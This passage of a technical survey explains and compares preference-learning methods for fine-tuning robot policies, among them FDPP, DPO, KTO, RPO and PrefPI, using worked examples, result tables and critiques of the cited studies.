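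Researchers therefore now often use general reward models to judge whether the robot finished its task, while the problem RAPL addresses, learning one person's preferences from a few rankings, has received less attention. The two approaches could be combined, although none of these studies tried it. A general model could discard the failed rollouts and an encoder adjusted to the user could rank the rest, so the user would not have to use any of their 20 rankings to teach the robot that dropping the cup is bad.

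## Fine-tuning the policy on preferred and rejected behaviour

Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights, so the robot can behave as the user wants without a separate scoring program. The developer needs examples of behaviour that somebody has judged, either by comparing pairs or by labelling each example good or bad. The developer can then train a reward model on these judgements and use it to improve the policy by reinforcement learning, or train the policy directly on the judged examples. Direct training needs no further trials on the robot, but it can make the preferred behaviour less likely even as the training loss keeps falling.

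### Reinforcement learning on a learned reward

FDPP fine-tunes the policy using a reward model, which Chen and colleagues trained on comparisons of single states. The reward for an action chunk is the sum of the model's scores for the states the robot passes through while executing it.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that earned high rewards, so it needs to know those probabilities. A diffusion policy does not supply them for a finished chunk, because many different denoising paths can end in the same chunk. Chen and colleagues therefore treat each denoising step as a separate decision. In one step, the network looks at the current images and the half-finished chunk A(k), computes a mean for the next version, and adds a little random noise to get A(k−1). The probability of that result is an ordinary bell curve around the mean. The training update follows the gradient

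E[r(S, A) · Σ ∇log p(A(k−1) | A(k), S)]

where S is what the robot observed, A is the finished chunk, r is its reward, and the sum runs over the denoising steps.

Suppose the mean for a command at one step is 0.30, and the added noise changes it to 0.35. The update moves the mean towards 0.35 if the finished chunk earns a high reward, and away from 0.35 if it earns a low one. All 50 steps share the same reward because only the finished chunk moves the robot. The method relies on the added noise, so it cannot be applied directly to a flow-matching policy whose steps are deterministic.

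The learned reward covers only the preference, so Chen and colleagues add a KL penalty to preserve the original task. They maximise

E[r(S, A)] − α Σ KL(adapted step ‖ base step)

The surrounding text makes clear that the KL term is a penalty, although the formula as printed adds it, which would reward the policy for drifting. Both versions of a step add the same amount of noise, so the divergence for one command is the squared difference between the two means, divided by 2σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the means differ by 0.02 at each of 50 steps and σ is 0.1 throughout, the total is 1.0. It is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished chunks, which would be much harder to compute.

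Chen and colleagues tested three preferences in simulation. In Push-T, a round pusher slides a T-shaped block onto a target, and the annotator wanted it to stay out of one corner of the workspace. The other two preferences, both in a stacking task, were for the blocks' centres to line up and for their sides to be parallel.

| | Preference, before and after | Success | Steps per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
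| Push-T: avoid the corner | 0% → 100% of rollouts | 98% → 90% | 58 → 120 |
| Stacking: line up the centres | 3.9 → 0.9 cm final offset | 88% → 92% | 122 → 131 |
| Stacking: line up the sides | 33.0° → 21.2° final angle | 88% → 96% | 122 → 118 |

The paper's text describes the Push-T percentages as the share of rollouts that enter the forbidden corner. That would mean fine-tuning had sent every rollout into the corner, so the percentages must be the share that avoid it.

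In Push-T, the preference required the pusher to take a longer route, so rollouts doubled in length and a few more of them failed. In stacking, following the preference should also help with the task, since well-aligned blocks are less likely to topple. However, it would take more than 400 test rollouts of each policy to show clearly that a rise from 88% to 92% was not due to chance.

The result also depends on the weight α. In Push-T, a large α left the policy almost unchanged, while a small one made task success fall sharply. The reward does not depend on the T-shaped block, so a policy that keeps the pusher far from the forbidden corner scores well without doing the task. In stacking, the effect of α was less regular. A developer therefore has to try several weights and measure task success at each.

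*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that each update in this kind of reinforcement learning needs fresh samples from the current model. For a robot, this means new rollouts, which are practical to collect in a simulator but much less so on a real robot.

### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimisation starts from the same goal, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. This problem has an exact solution:

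π*(a | s) = base(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the chips example, if the edge grasp has a reward of 2, the squeeze has a reward of 1 and β is 1, the best policy holds the edges 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the base policy. Lowering β to 0.25 weakens the penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the figure rises to 93%.

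The same equation, solved for the reward, gives

r(s, a) = β log(π*(a | s) / base(a | s)) + β log Z(s)

So any policy implies a reward, which anyone can calculate by comparing its probabilities with the base policy's. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(s) is the same for two actions in the same situation, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

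loss = −log σ(β log(π(a⁺)/base(a⁺)) − β log(π(a⁻)/base(a⁻)))

Here a⁺ is the preferred action and a⁻ is the rejected one. Training needs only the recorded pairs and a frozen copy of the base policy, which usually serves as the reference.

Token-based policies such as OpenVLA supply these probabilities directly. Diffusion policies need a substitute, and Diffusion-DPO, first developed for image generators, provides one. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the loss for a whole denoising path is at most an average of the losses for its single steps, so training can minimise that average instead. Each step again follows a bell curve, so its log-probability is, up to constants, the negative squared error of the network's prediction.

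In practice, the program takes a chunk from a demonstration, adds a known amount of noise, and has both networks predict what it added. Let m be the adapted policy's squared error and m_ref the reference policy's. Rho and colleagues, who used Diffusion-DPO as a baseline, write the loss as

loss = −log σ(β[(m_ref⁺ − m⁺) + (m⁻ − m_ref⁻)])

The first bracket measures how much better the policy has become at reproducing the preferred chunk, and the second measures how much worse it has become at reproducing the rejected one. The margin is their sum. A flow-matching policy can use the same formula with the error in its predicted direction.

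Z(s) cancels only when both actions belong to the same situation, which is often not the case in robotics. Rho and colleagues paired preferred and rejected samples at random, so the gripper might be above the bag in one and already lifting in the other. The loss still trains the policy to favour one set of recordings over the other, but it no longer follows exactly from the derivation.

### When the preferred behaviour becomes less likely

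The loss depends only on the margin, which a policy can widen in a harmful way. Suppose the reference error is 0.10 on both chunks and β is 10.

| | Error on preferred | Error on rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Intended change | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Harmful change | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The harmful change has the lowest loss, although it makes the policy worse at producing the behaviour the user wants. Training tends to favour this change because the error on the preferred chunk can fall by at most 0.10, while the error on the rejected chunk can grow without limit. The two chunks often share most of their motion, so increasing the error on the rejected chunk also increases it on the preferred one.

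If the policy in the chips example goes from 20% edge grasps and 80% squeezes to 40% and 60%, the difference in log-ratios is 0.98. If both grasps instead fall to 10% each, the difference is 1.39, which DPO counts as better even though in the other 80% of rollouts the robot now does something that nobody has judged.

In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded an extreme case on a real two-armed robot. They used plain DPO to train a flow-matching VLA to pack cosmetics containers into narrow slots. The implied reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100, while the margin stayed positive. The robot then succeeded in 13% of trials, and in 5% when the containers started in areas the original training had not covered.

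Rho and colleagues ran into the same instability and limited how much the rejected chunk can contribute. Their version of the loss counts an increase of at most 0.02 in that chunk's error and penalises anything beyond that. In the example, the intended change still has a margin of 0.04, but the harmful one now has a margin of −0.02 + 0.02 = 0, so the loss ranks them correctly.

Wu and colleagues added two terms. One is plain fine-tuning, which directly reduces the error on the preferred chunk. The other is a penalty on the implied reward r of each chunk, whether preferred or rejected:

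penalty(r) = −½[log σ(r) + log σ(−r)]

The penalty is smallest when r is zero and grows in both directions, reaching about 50 at r = −100. It stops large drifts but hardly affects small ones. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used, the intended change in the example has a total loss of 0.76 and the harmful change 0.80. Without the plain fine-tuning term, the harmful change would still have a slightly lower loss than the intended one.

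They tested the parts separately on the packing task, after one round of training.

| Training loss | Success, familiar positions | Success, new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13% | 5% |
| DPO and plain fine-tuning | 87% | 70% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and penalty | 88% | 81% |
| DPO, penalty and plain fine-tuning | 94% | 91% |

Combining DPO with plain fine-tuning did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning alone. The combination kept the error on preferred actions low but didn't limit the error on rejected ones. The rejected examples helped only after the penalty was added, and they helped most in unfamiliar positions.

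A falling loss or a growing margin is not enough evidence that training is working, so a developer should track the error on preferred examples separately and compare it with the reference policy's error, ideally on demonstrations kept out of training.

### Single labels and similar examples

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from individual examples marked good or bad instead of from pairs. It is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that each additional gain or loss matters less to them. *KTO* (2024) reports that the method matched or beat training on pairs in its experiments with language models.

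Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted it to diffusion models. Written with the errors used above, training maximises

σ(q · [β(m_ref − m) − Q])

for each example, where q is 1 for a good example and −1 for a bad one. Q is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall, and it is never below zero.

The S-shaped function σ flattens out at both ends. Once a bad example is unlikely enough, making it even less likely adds almost nothing to the score, so it can no longer make up for a loss on a good example. Whether this helps depends on β. With Q at zero and β at 10, the intended change in the example scores 1.10 in total under KTO and the harmful one 1.14, so the harmful change still scores higher, as it does under DPO at any β. With β at 100, the intended change scores higher under KTO, at 1.76 against 1.12.

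Li and colleagues trained an image generator on about 240,000 liked and 690,000 disliked images. On five automatic scorers, its images scored higher than those of a Diffusion-DPO model in 52% to 78% of comparisons. This result from unbalanced data is encouraging for robotics, where a base policy may produce many more bad rollouts than good ones.

Relative preference optimisation (RPO) keeps the pairs but chooses them more carefully. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, compare each preferred example with every rejected one in the training batch, and give more weight to similar ones:

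ω(i, j) ∝ exp(−(1 − similarity(i, j)) / τ)

The weights for each preferred example add up to 1, and τ controls how sharply they favour close matches. With τ = 0.15, two rejected examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Training therefore mostly compares moments that look alike to the robot, which partly fixes the problem of random pairing.

Gu and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles teaching a robot a new style. They trained two image generators to produce pictures in a preferred style (Van Gogh, pencil sketch or winter scene) and measured the distance between the generated and preferred pictures, where lower is better. For the smaller generator and the Van Gogh style, plain fine-tuning on the preferred pictures reached 15.3, RPO 42.2 and DPO 91.8. After a first round of plain fine-tuning, RPO reached 13.3, more plain fine-tuning 14.7 and DPO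 47.5. Plain fine-tuning was the best first step and RPO the best second step for all three styles and both generators. A developer whose base policy rarely shows the wanted style should probably also train it to imitate preferred behaviour first, and contrast that with rejected behaviour afterwards.

### Folding clothes in nine ways

Moletta and colleagues compared these methods on real robot arms, with folding styles as the preferences. They also combined KTO and RPO into a method called RKO. It learns from single labels, as KTO does, but gives more weight to preferred examples that resemble a rejected one, and to rejected examples that resemble many preferred ones. Training therefore concentrates on moments where the two styles are easy to confuse. (The formulas for KTO and RKO in their paper have the two errors the wrong way round, which would reward larger errors on preferred demonstrations.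 The formula above follows Li and colleagues.)

The study covered trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, with three folding styles for each. For each garment, the styles rotated through three roles, with one providing the preferred demonstrations, another the rejected ones, and the third the demonstrations used to train the reference policy. The reference policy could therefore already fold the garment, but in a style that was neither preferred nor rejected.

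Each policy had ten runs per style. A run earned partial credit for each correct pick and place, up to a total of 1. The table averages the scores over the three styles for each garment.

| | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | Styles on which it beat plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 5 of 9 |
| RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 7 of 9 |
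| KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 8 of 9 |
| RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 9 of 9 |

DPO scored below plain fine-tuning on four of the nine styles and averaged slightly lower across all nine (0.55 versus 0.56). Only RKO's scores support Moletta and colleagues' claim that preference methods consistently beat the baseline.

The scores varied a great deal from run to run. On the first trousers style, RKO averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.17, and plain fine-tuning averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.38. That was RKO's largest lead, and with ten runs each it could still be due to chance. The better evidence is that RKO scored higher than plain fine-tuning on all nine styles. If the two methods were equally good and the nine comparisons were independent, that would happen in only one of 512 studies on average. RKO's lead over KTO is much less certain, because it scored higher on six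 styles and lower on three.

Moletta and colleagues also varied the number of preferred demonstrations from 20 to 95 for one trousers style and one sleeves style. RKO did worst of all the methods with 20 demonstrations of the trousers style, and the arms often strayed into positions they could not recover from. Across all the amounts tested, RKO had an estimated 87% probability of being better than plain fine-tuning on trousers and 70% on sleeves. Removing the similarity weights lowered RKO's scores.

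The comparison also gave the preference methods two extra inputs, the 60 rejected demonstrations and the reference policy. Plain fine-tuning used only the 60 preferred demonstrations and started from a policy trained on a separate folding task. The results therefore show that old recordings of other styles are worth using, but not how much of the gain came from the loss functions. Plain fine-tuning from the same reference policy would have been a more informative baseline.

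The way Moletta and colleagues selected policies may also have hurt DPO in particular. For each preference method, they kept the version of the policy with the largest reward gap between preferred and rejected demonstrations. That gap can grow even as the preferred fold becomes less likely, so this selection may have favoured damaged policies.

### Preference training for vision-language-action models

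In the cloth-folding study, every style produced an acceptable fold, and the robot had to learn the preferred one. The robot-arm study by Tian and colleagues, which also used DPO, likewise concerns preferences about how a robot performs a task. Most preference training of VLAs has had other aims.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early example, applied DPO to OpenVLA and compared whole rollouts instead of single actions. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the loss keeps the same form. A vision-language model divided each task into stages, and a language model wrote formulas for each stage that penalised, for example, collisions or longer paths. GRAPE scored each rollout by combining these penalties with a bonus for success and the policy's own log-probability of the rollout. It then paired the best rollouts with the worst,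 without any rankings from users.

By changing the limits on the costs, Zhang and colleagues could train for different goals. These are their results on a real robot:

| Training goal | Collision rate | Steps per rollout | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 53% | 142 | 35% |
| Safety | 30% | 146 | 54% |
| Efficiency | 58% | 126 | 52% |
| Task completion | 39% | 132 | 58% |

The safety version collided least and the efficiency version was quickest, so the training did change how the robot behaved. But the base policy failed about two-thirds of the time, and every version mainly made it more competent. The researchers chose the goals, and users would have no influence on the ranking if they cared about something the language model did not turn into a formula. Using the policy's log-probability also favours behaviour it already tends to produce, which disadvantages users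 with unusual preferences.

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRAPE's training loop to make a robot's descriptions match its actions. The robot writes down its next step, such as moving the green circle near the green star, before acting on it. A separate network scores how well the words match the motion and the scene, and the best and worst of several attempts become the preferred and rejected examples. The method trains only the part that writes the words, and it performed about as well as full supervised fine-tuning. Preferring accurate descriptions may help a user understand the robot, but it does not adjust the robot's behaviour to their taste.

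Comparing whole rollouts trains the policy to make every action in the preferred rollout more likely and every action in the rejected one less likely. If two rollouts of 140 steps differ only in how the gripper closes, the few actions that mattered make up a small part of the training signal. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that whole-rollout comparison worked better than step-by-step DPO, with average success of 50.3% compared with 39.3% on 30 real tasks. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with FlowPRO, which was 3 to 7 percentage points better than whole-rollout comparison on each task. The results may differ because FlowPRO deliberately pairs two actions for the same situation.

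One way to collect preferred and rejected examples is to let an operator rewind the robot. When the robot is about to make a mistake, the operator stops it and returns it to where it was before the trouble began. The motion from that point until the stop becomes the rejected example. A headset shows the operator the earlier camera image so that they can put the objects back where they were. The operator then demonstrates the right motion, which becomes the preferred example.

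The rejected and corrected motions start at the same point but soon separate, so most situations on the rejected path have no preferred action. Software supplies these actions by generating a short, smooth path from the rejected motion to the nearest part of the corrected one. For situations on the corrected path, it enters the same action as both preferred and rejected, so the comparison cancels out and only plain fine-tuning and the penalty on drift remain.

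Wu and colleagues tested this on four tasks that need two arms, such as inserting a USB plug and putting a cap on a pen. Each task took 90 to 161 corrections over three rounds, after 298 to 773 ordinary demonstrations. Starting from π0.5, FlowPRO succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, based on three training runs per task and 100 trials of each. Training on the corrected motions alone gave 82% to 86%, or 87% to 93% when the newest corrections made up a larger share of each training batch. FlowPRO beat that stronger baseline by six or seven points on every task. Much of its advantage over ordinary correction training therefore came from training on the newest corrections more often, and the rest from using the rejected motions.

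These corrections all addressed mistakes, so FlowPRO optimised task success. The same procedure could teach a user's preference if the user rewound the robot whenever it squeezed the bag and then demonstrated an edge grasp. Both motions would lift the bag, so the pair would isolate the difference the user cares about. But someone would have to drive the arm to demonstrate each grasp, and the user would have to stop the robot during motions that look successful to anyone else.

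## Reaching behaviour the policy has never shown

Users can only choose among the behaviours the robot shows them. Suppose a user wants the arm to carry a bowl 20 cm above the table, but every rollout stays near 10 cm. No comparison will include a 20 cm carry, so one round of training on the user's choices will at best make the policy repeat its highest attempts.

The wanted behaviour then lies outside the policy's effective support. Rho and colleagues define effective support using a small probability threshold, but the practical threshold depends on how often the robot runs. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts has a 96% chance of not appearing in 40, so a household can treat it as outside the support. A company that collects 10,000 rollouts would see it about ten times.

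Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that a cloned policy can never take some actions that the demonstrators sometimes take, because none of the recordings included them. In such cases, fine-tuning that relies on the policy's own rollouts cannot match the demonstrators, however long it runs. If the policy does take an action, but only 1% as often as the demonstrators do, finding it takes about 100 times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrators.

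### The PrefPI loop

PrefPI, which Rho and colleagues published in September 2026, asks the user again after every small change. Each round has four steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy, typically 40 times.
2. The user picks the best few rollouts. In the π0.5 experiments, the program first discarded rollouts that failed the task, then kept the top 40% of the rest.
3. Training teaches one network two modes. The first imitates the preferred rollouts, and the second imitates every successful rollout collected so far.
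4. Classifier-free guidance combines the two modes into the policy for the next round.

Both modes share the same weights. The program selects the preferred mode by putting a marker in front of the instruction. On its own, "put the bowl on the stove" means doing it in any way that worked, but with the marker it means doing it the way the user picked.

Classifier-free guidance comes from image generators, where it exaggerates the difference that a caption makes to a picture. Here it exaggerates the difference between preferred and ordinary behaviour. At each denoising step the network makes one prediction in each mode, and the program combines them:

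v = v_all + w · (v_preferred − v_all)

The number w is the guidance strength. If the ordinary mode predicts a direction of 0.2 for some command, the preferred mode predicts 0.3, and w is 5, the program uses 0.7.

In idealised form, this changes the probability of a whole rollout τ to

p_new(τ) ∝ p(τ) · (p⁺(τ) / p(τ))^w

where p describes ordinary behaviour and p⁺ describes preferred behaviour. Suppose the carrying heights follow two bell curves of equal width, centred on 10 cm for ordinary rollouts and 12 cm for preferred ones. The logarithm of the ratio p⁺/p is then a straight line that rises with height, so multiplying by the ratio shifts the curve upwards without changing its width. The new centre is 10 + 2w. A strength of 0 leaves it at 10 cm, and a strength of 5 moves it to 20 cm. If the standard deviation is 2 cm, the original policy would reach 20 cm in about one rollout out of 3.5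 million.

At a strength of 1, p cancels from the formula and only p⁺ remains. The policy then reproduces the selected rollouts, as it would after plain imitation. Producing behaviour beyond what the user picked requires a higher strength. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, had already used guidance this way to improve simulated policies, though with numerical rewards or goals instead of a user's choices. They point out that an operator can change the strength at run time and so try several values without retraining.

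### What the proof leaves out

Rho and colleagues prove that raising the guidance strength w never lowers the user's average satisfaction if better rollouts are at least as likely to be selected as worse ones. Average satisfaction changes with w at a rate equal to the covariance between satisfaction and the logarithm of the selection probability. Under this assumption, the selection probability never falls as satisfaction rises, so the covariance cannot be negative.

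The result holds only if the network has learned both distributions perfectly, the ordinary mode matches the current policy, and guidance acts on whole rollouts. The practical algorithm meets none of these conditions. Its ordinary mode learns from successes in all rounds, a departure that Rho and colleagues acknowledge. The preferred set holds the latest 40 selected rollouts, so it mixes choices from several rounds. Guidance acts on chunks of ten commands, and the robot executes five of them before planning again. The proof also doesn't cover task success, which can fall while satisfaction with the carrying height rises.

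The exact formula would not shift the policy's behaviour very far either. When the user picks 16 rollouts out of 40, the average chance of selection is 40%, and no rollout's chance can exceed 100%. The true ratio p⁺/p therefore never exceeds 2.5, whereas in the bell-curve example it grows without limit. If heights average 10 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, exact guidance at a strength of 5 would raise the average to only a little over 12 cm. The rest of the shift probably comes from the network, which learns a smooth trend from the selected rollouts and extends it to heights absent from its training data.

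Research on image generators supports this explanation. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves for simple distributions that guidance does not sample from the distribution in the formula. As the strength rises, samples crowd towards the edge of the target group furthest from the other group. If the network's predictions contain any error, a high enough strength can push samples out of the training distribution. This distorts images, but PrefPI needs the policy to leave its old distribution, with no guarantee that the robot can still do its task afterwards.

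Physical Intelligence encountered this problem on real robots. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used guidance to favour actions that a learned value function rated highly. They found that strong guidance could make motions too aggressive, and kept its strength to moderate values such as 1.5 to 2.5. PrefPI used a guidance strength of 5 with π0.5.

### Results with π0.5

Rho and colleagues tested the method on simulated LIBERO tasks and on a real arm that put a red cube on a plate.

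| Preference | Labelled rollouts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Finish sooner, three simulated tasks | 400 per task | 25% to 38% faster |
| Lift the bowl higher, simulation | 320 | 65% higher |
| Push the plate further sideways, simulation | 200 | 106% further |
| Carry the cube higher, real arm | 150 | 10.7 → 19.8 cm |
| Finish sooner, real arm | 150 | 19.8 → 10.8 seconds |
| Throw the cube further, real arm | 30 per round | about 4.5 times as far |

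In most of the simulated experiments, success stayed above 90% during the early rounds, which produced about half of the total shift. Steering further lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points. On the real arm, success stayed above 90% in most rounds. The percentages in the table come from the paper's results section. Its introduction gives larger changes for the simulated detours, from about 15 to 37 cm for the bowl and from 4 to 12 cm for the plate, which would be increases of roughly 150% and 200%.

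Changing a policy that already worked took 150 labels on the real arm. Someone with a new robot would also need the 100 demonstrations used to first train π0.5 on the task.

The "user" was also simpler than a person. In simulation, a program ranked the rollouts by completion time or by a distance such as the bowl's greatest height. The real-arm preferences were for speed, height and throwing distance, which anyone could measure with a stopwatch or a ruler. Someone who can write down a formula for what they want may not need preference learning. A person judging by eye would choose less accurately. If their impression of height had a correlation of 0.5 with the true height, the selected rollouts would on average differ from the average height by half as much, and each round would change the policy less.

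These preferences were all matters of degree, so each round offered the user something slightly better than the last. Other preferences have no workable intermediate steps. For example, a user may want the robot to support a bag of chips from below, but every grasp between the edge and the underside may drop it. PrefPI would discard those failed grasps, so the user would never see them.

### Equal numbers of labels

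Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with four other methods on three simulated tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark. In each round, every method received the same number of labelled rollouts, all generated by its latest policy. In all three tasks, the desired behaviour was outside the initial policy's effective support.

| Method | Moving the can's final position | Moving the can faster | Taking a detour while reaching |
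|---|---|---|---|
| PrefPI | Largest shift | Largest shift | Large shift, but success fell to about 30% |
| FDPP | Smaller shift than PrefPI | No meaningful improvement | Larger shift and higher success than PrefPI |
| DPO | Smaller shift than PrefPI | Smaller shift than PrefPI | Smaller shift than PrefPI |
| Filtered imitation | Little shift | Little shift | Little shift |
| DSRL | Little shift | Little shift | Little shift |

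Filtered imitation uses no guidance and retrains the policy on the preferred rollouts in every round. If it kept the top 40% each time and imitated them perfectly, after ten rounds the policy would reproduce roughly the top 0.01% of its original behaviour. In the detour task, the initial detours hardly varied, so even that selection would raise their average only from 1.90 to about 1.99 cm.

*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) reports a similar effect in real data. In DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, the fastest episodes were 1.5 times as fast as the average, but a policy trained only on those episodes ran 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all of them.

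DSRL can only produce behaviour that some starting noise generates. It may also have done worse than usual because Rho and colleagues trained it only on the labelled rollouts, without further practice. A related approach, which adds small learned corrections to a frozen policy's commands, can go somewhat further, but *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) concludes that this approach cannot discover fundamentally different strategies.

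FDPP collected 50 extra rollouts per round for its reinforcement learning, so it used about twice as much robot time as PrefPI for the same number of labels. The extra time hardly matters in a simulator, so FDPP is also worth trying if the task can be simulated, particularly if the base policy's rollouts are nearly identical. On a real arm, the extra rollouts could take more time than the labelling.

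The comparison is fairer than many because Rho and colleagues stabilised DPO and retrained the reward models for FDPP and DSRL in every round. But they adapted the competing methods themselves, and their own method, PrefPI, clearly won on only two of the three tasks.

### Why variety in the base policy matters

Selection gives the policy a direction only if the rollouts differ. If heights follow a bell curve, the average of the top 40% is about one standard deviation above the average of the whole batch. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, guidance has a difference of about 2 cm to amplify. In the detour task the difference was about 0.02 cm, so under the bell-curve model a strength of 5 would amplify it to only 0.1 cm.

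To test the effect of variety, Rho and colleagues trained two versions of π0.5 on 100 synthetic demonstrations each. The carrying height averaged 15 cm in both sets, but it ranged evenly from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one and from 14 to 16 cm in the other.

| Demonstrated heights | Height after PrefPI | Success after PrefPI |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5–17.5 cm | about 24 cm | above 85% |
| 14–16 cm | about 20 cm | about 50% |

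Both policies went well beyond their highest demonstration, the one with more varied training by about 6.5 cm and the other by about 4 cm. The more varied policy also stayed more reliable, so variety gave it more than a head start. Rho and colleagues suggest that a policy that has practised at many heights copes better with new ones, and that more distinct rollouts give guidance a clearer direction. The test covered only one task with three random seeds, but the two policies differed only in the spread of their demonstrations.

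Developers can add variety before they know what any user wants. Wagenmaker and colleagues do this by making the policy less certain where it has seen few demonstrations. In their simplest version, the policy behaves as if it had seen one extra example of every possible action. If all 20 recorded grasps squeeze the middle and the only alternative is the edge, ordinary cloning gives an edge grasp zero probability. The modified rule gives it a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, so 50 rollouts would have about a 90% chance of including at least one edge grasp.

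For real robot policies, the method trains many networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measures how much the networks disagree in each situation. It then adds noise of about that size to the demonstrated actions and trains the policy on the result. In 16 simulated kitchen tasks, this barely changed the initial success rate, which was 24% compared with 22% for ordinary cloning. But after each policy used 2,000 practice rollouts per task to learn which of its sampled actions to choose, the policy trained with noise reached 63% and the ordinary one 36%. On a real arm, with ten demonstrations and 100 practice rollouts, the policy trained with noise put a corn cob in a pot in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 5 for ordinary cloning.

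These experiments rewarded task success, and the added variety reflects a shortage of data rather than differences in taste. If 1,000 operators all squeeze the bag, the simple rule gives the edge grasp a probability of only 0.1%. A developer preparing for preferences about height or grip would do better to ask demonstrators to vary height and grip on purpose.

### Iterating or recording demonstrations

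If someone can drive the arm well, collecting a few demonstrations often takes less time than running several rounds of PrefPI. At 20 seconds each, 150 rollouts take 50 minutes of robot motion, plus resets and retraining between rounds. Twenty demonstrations of the same length take less than seven minutes. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) used 20 demonstrations per task to adapt π0 and π0.5 to real tasks, most of which they had almost never completed before. Even one demonstration can help, although *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) found that it taught the robot only the rough course of a task, and that the robot then needed practice to become reliable.

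Even if the rollouts vary, demonstrations are the better choice when the user wants a different kind of motion or there is no useful halfway point. Iterating makes more sense when the preference is a matter of degree and the user cannot comfortably operate the robot. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants rated the physical demand of answering preference questions at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 for guiding an arm by hand to correct it, although these ratings came from separate groups of only 12 people. Iterating also helps users who don't know how high is high enough until they see it.

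The two approaches can be combined. A few demonstrations at different heights could give the policy enough variety for PrefPI to work with, though nobody appears to have tested this. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the program treats the operator's motion as preferred to what the robot was about to do. It uses these comparisons to guide a frozen policy.

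If users only want the robot to work faster, the developer should first try speeding up its existing motions. *SAIL* (2025) ran real robots up to 3.2 times as fast as their demonstrations by changing how they carried out the policy's commands, without preference labels. Faster execution can reduce success, so the developer should raise the speed gradually.

### When to stop

PrefPI has no built-in stopping point, so the policy keeps moving upwards if the user keeps picking the highest rollouts. Even a single round can overshoot. In the bell-curve example, a user who wants 15 cm would get 20 cm at a strength of 5. Lowering the strength to 2.5 would give 15 cm without another round of training.

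A falling success rate is the most important warning sign. A batch of 40 attempts gives only a rough estimate of that rate, since 36 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 96%. One slightly worse round is weak evidence of a decline, but two in a row justify a longer test before continuing. The operator should save the policy after every round, because an earlier version may show most of the desired change in behaviour with fewer failures.

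Another reason to stop is that further rounds achieve little. On the real arm, the first three rounds raised the carrying height by 9.1 cm, and three more added 0.6 cm. The operator should also watch whether the rollouts are becoming alike, since the user's choices then provide less and less information. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning often reduces varied behaviour to a single way of doing the task, according to *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026).

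The operator should stop the robot immediately if its motion becomes jerky or forceful, even if it still completes the task. The operator can then lower the guidance strength or return to an earlier version. Amin and colleagues restart training from the original pretrained weights in each round to avoid gradual drift, whereas PrefPI continues from the previous round's weights. Rho and colleagues measured success only on the task they were steering, so a policy that passes all these checks may still have become worse at other tasks.

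## Keeping general competence during fine-tuning

Training a robot to hold a bag of chips by its edges can make it worse at putting plates in a rack. When training on new data causes a sharp loss of earlier skills, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Its severity depends on the data, the training method and the size of the network.

### Why narrow data erodes a broad policy

A policy uses largely the same weights for every task. Fine-tuning on one task changes those weights to reduce the error on that task, and nothing in the training loss registers damage to the others. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, use a standard approximation to describe the damage. If training changes the weights by Δ, the loss on earlier tasks rises by about

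½ Δᵀ F Δ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the loss on the earlier tasks is to each weight. Suppose one weight has a sensitivity of 10 and another 0.1. Changing the first by 0.1 raises that loss by 0.05, while the same change to the second raises it by only 0.0005.

A new task's updates are less likely to change the sensitive weights in a large network than in a small one. Hu and colleagues measured the average sensitivity along the direction of a new task's updates, on a scale where the most sensitive weight counts as 1. The average was 0.02 in a VLA with seven billion parameters and 0.16 in a policy with 12 million.

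Narrow datasets also cover very few scenes. In one experiment by Yadav and colleagues, 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard all used the same setup, with five starting positions for the eraser and two orientations. A policy can fit such data by memorising the setup, and then fail when the whiteboard is different.

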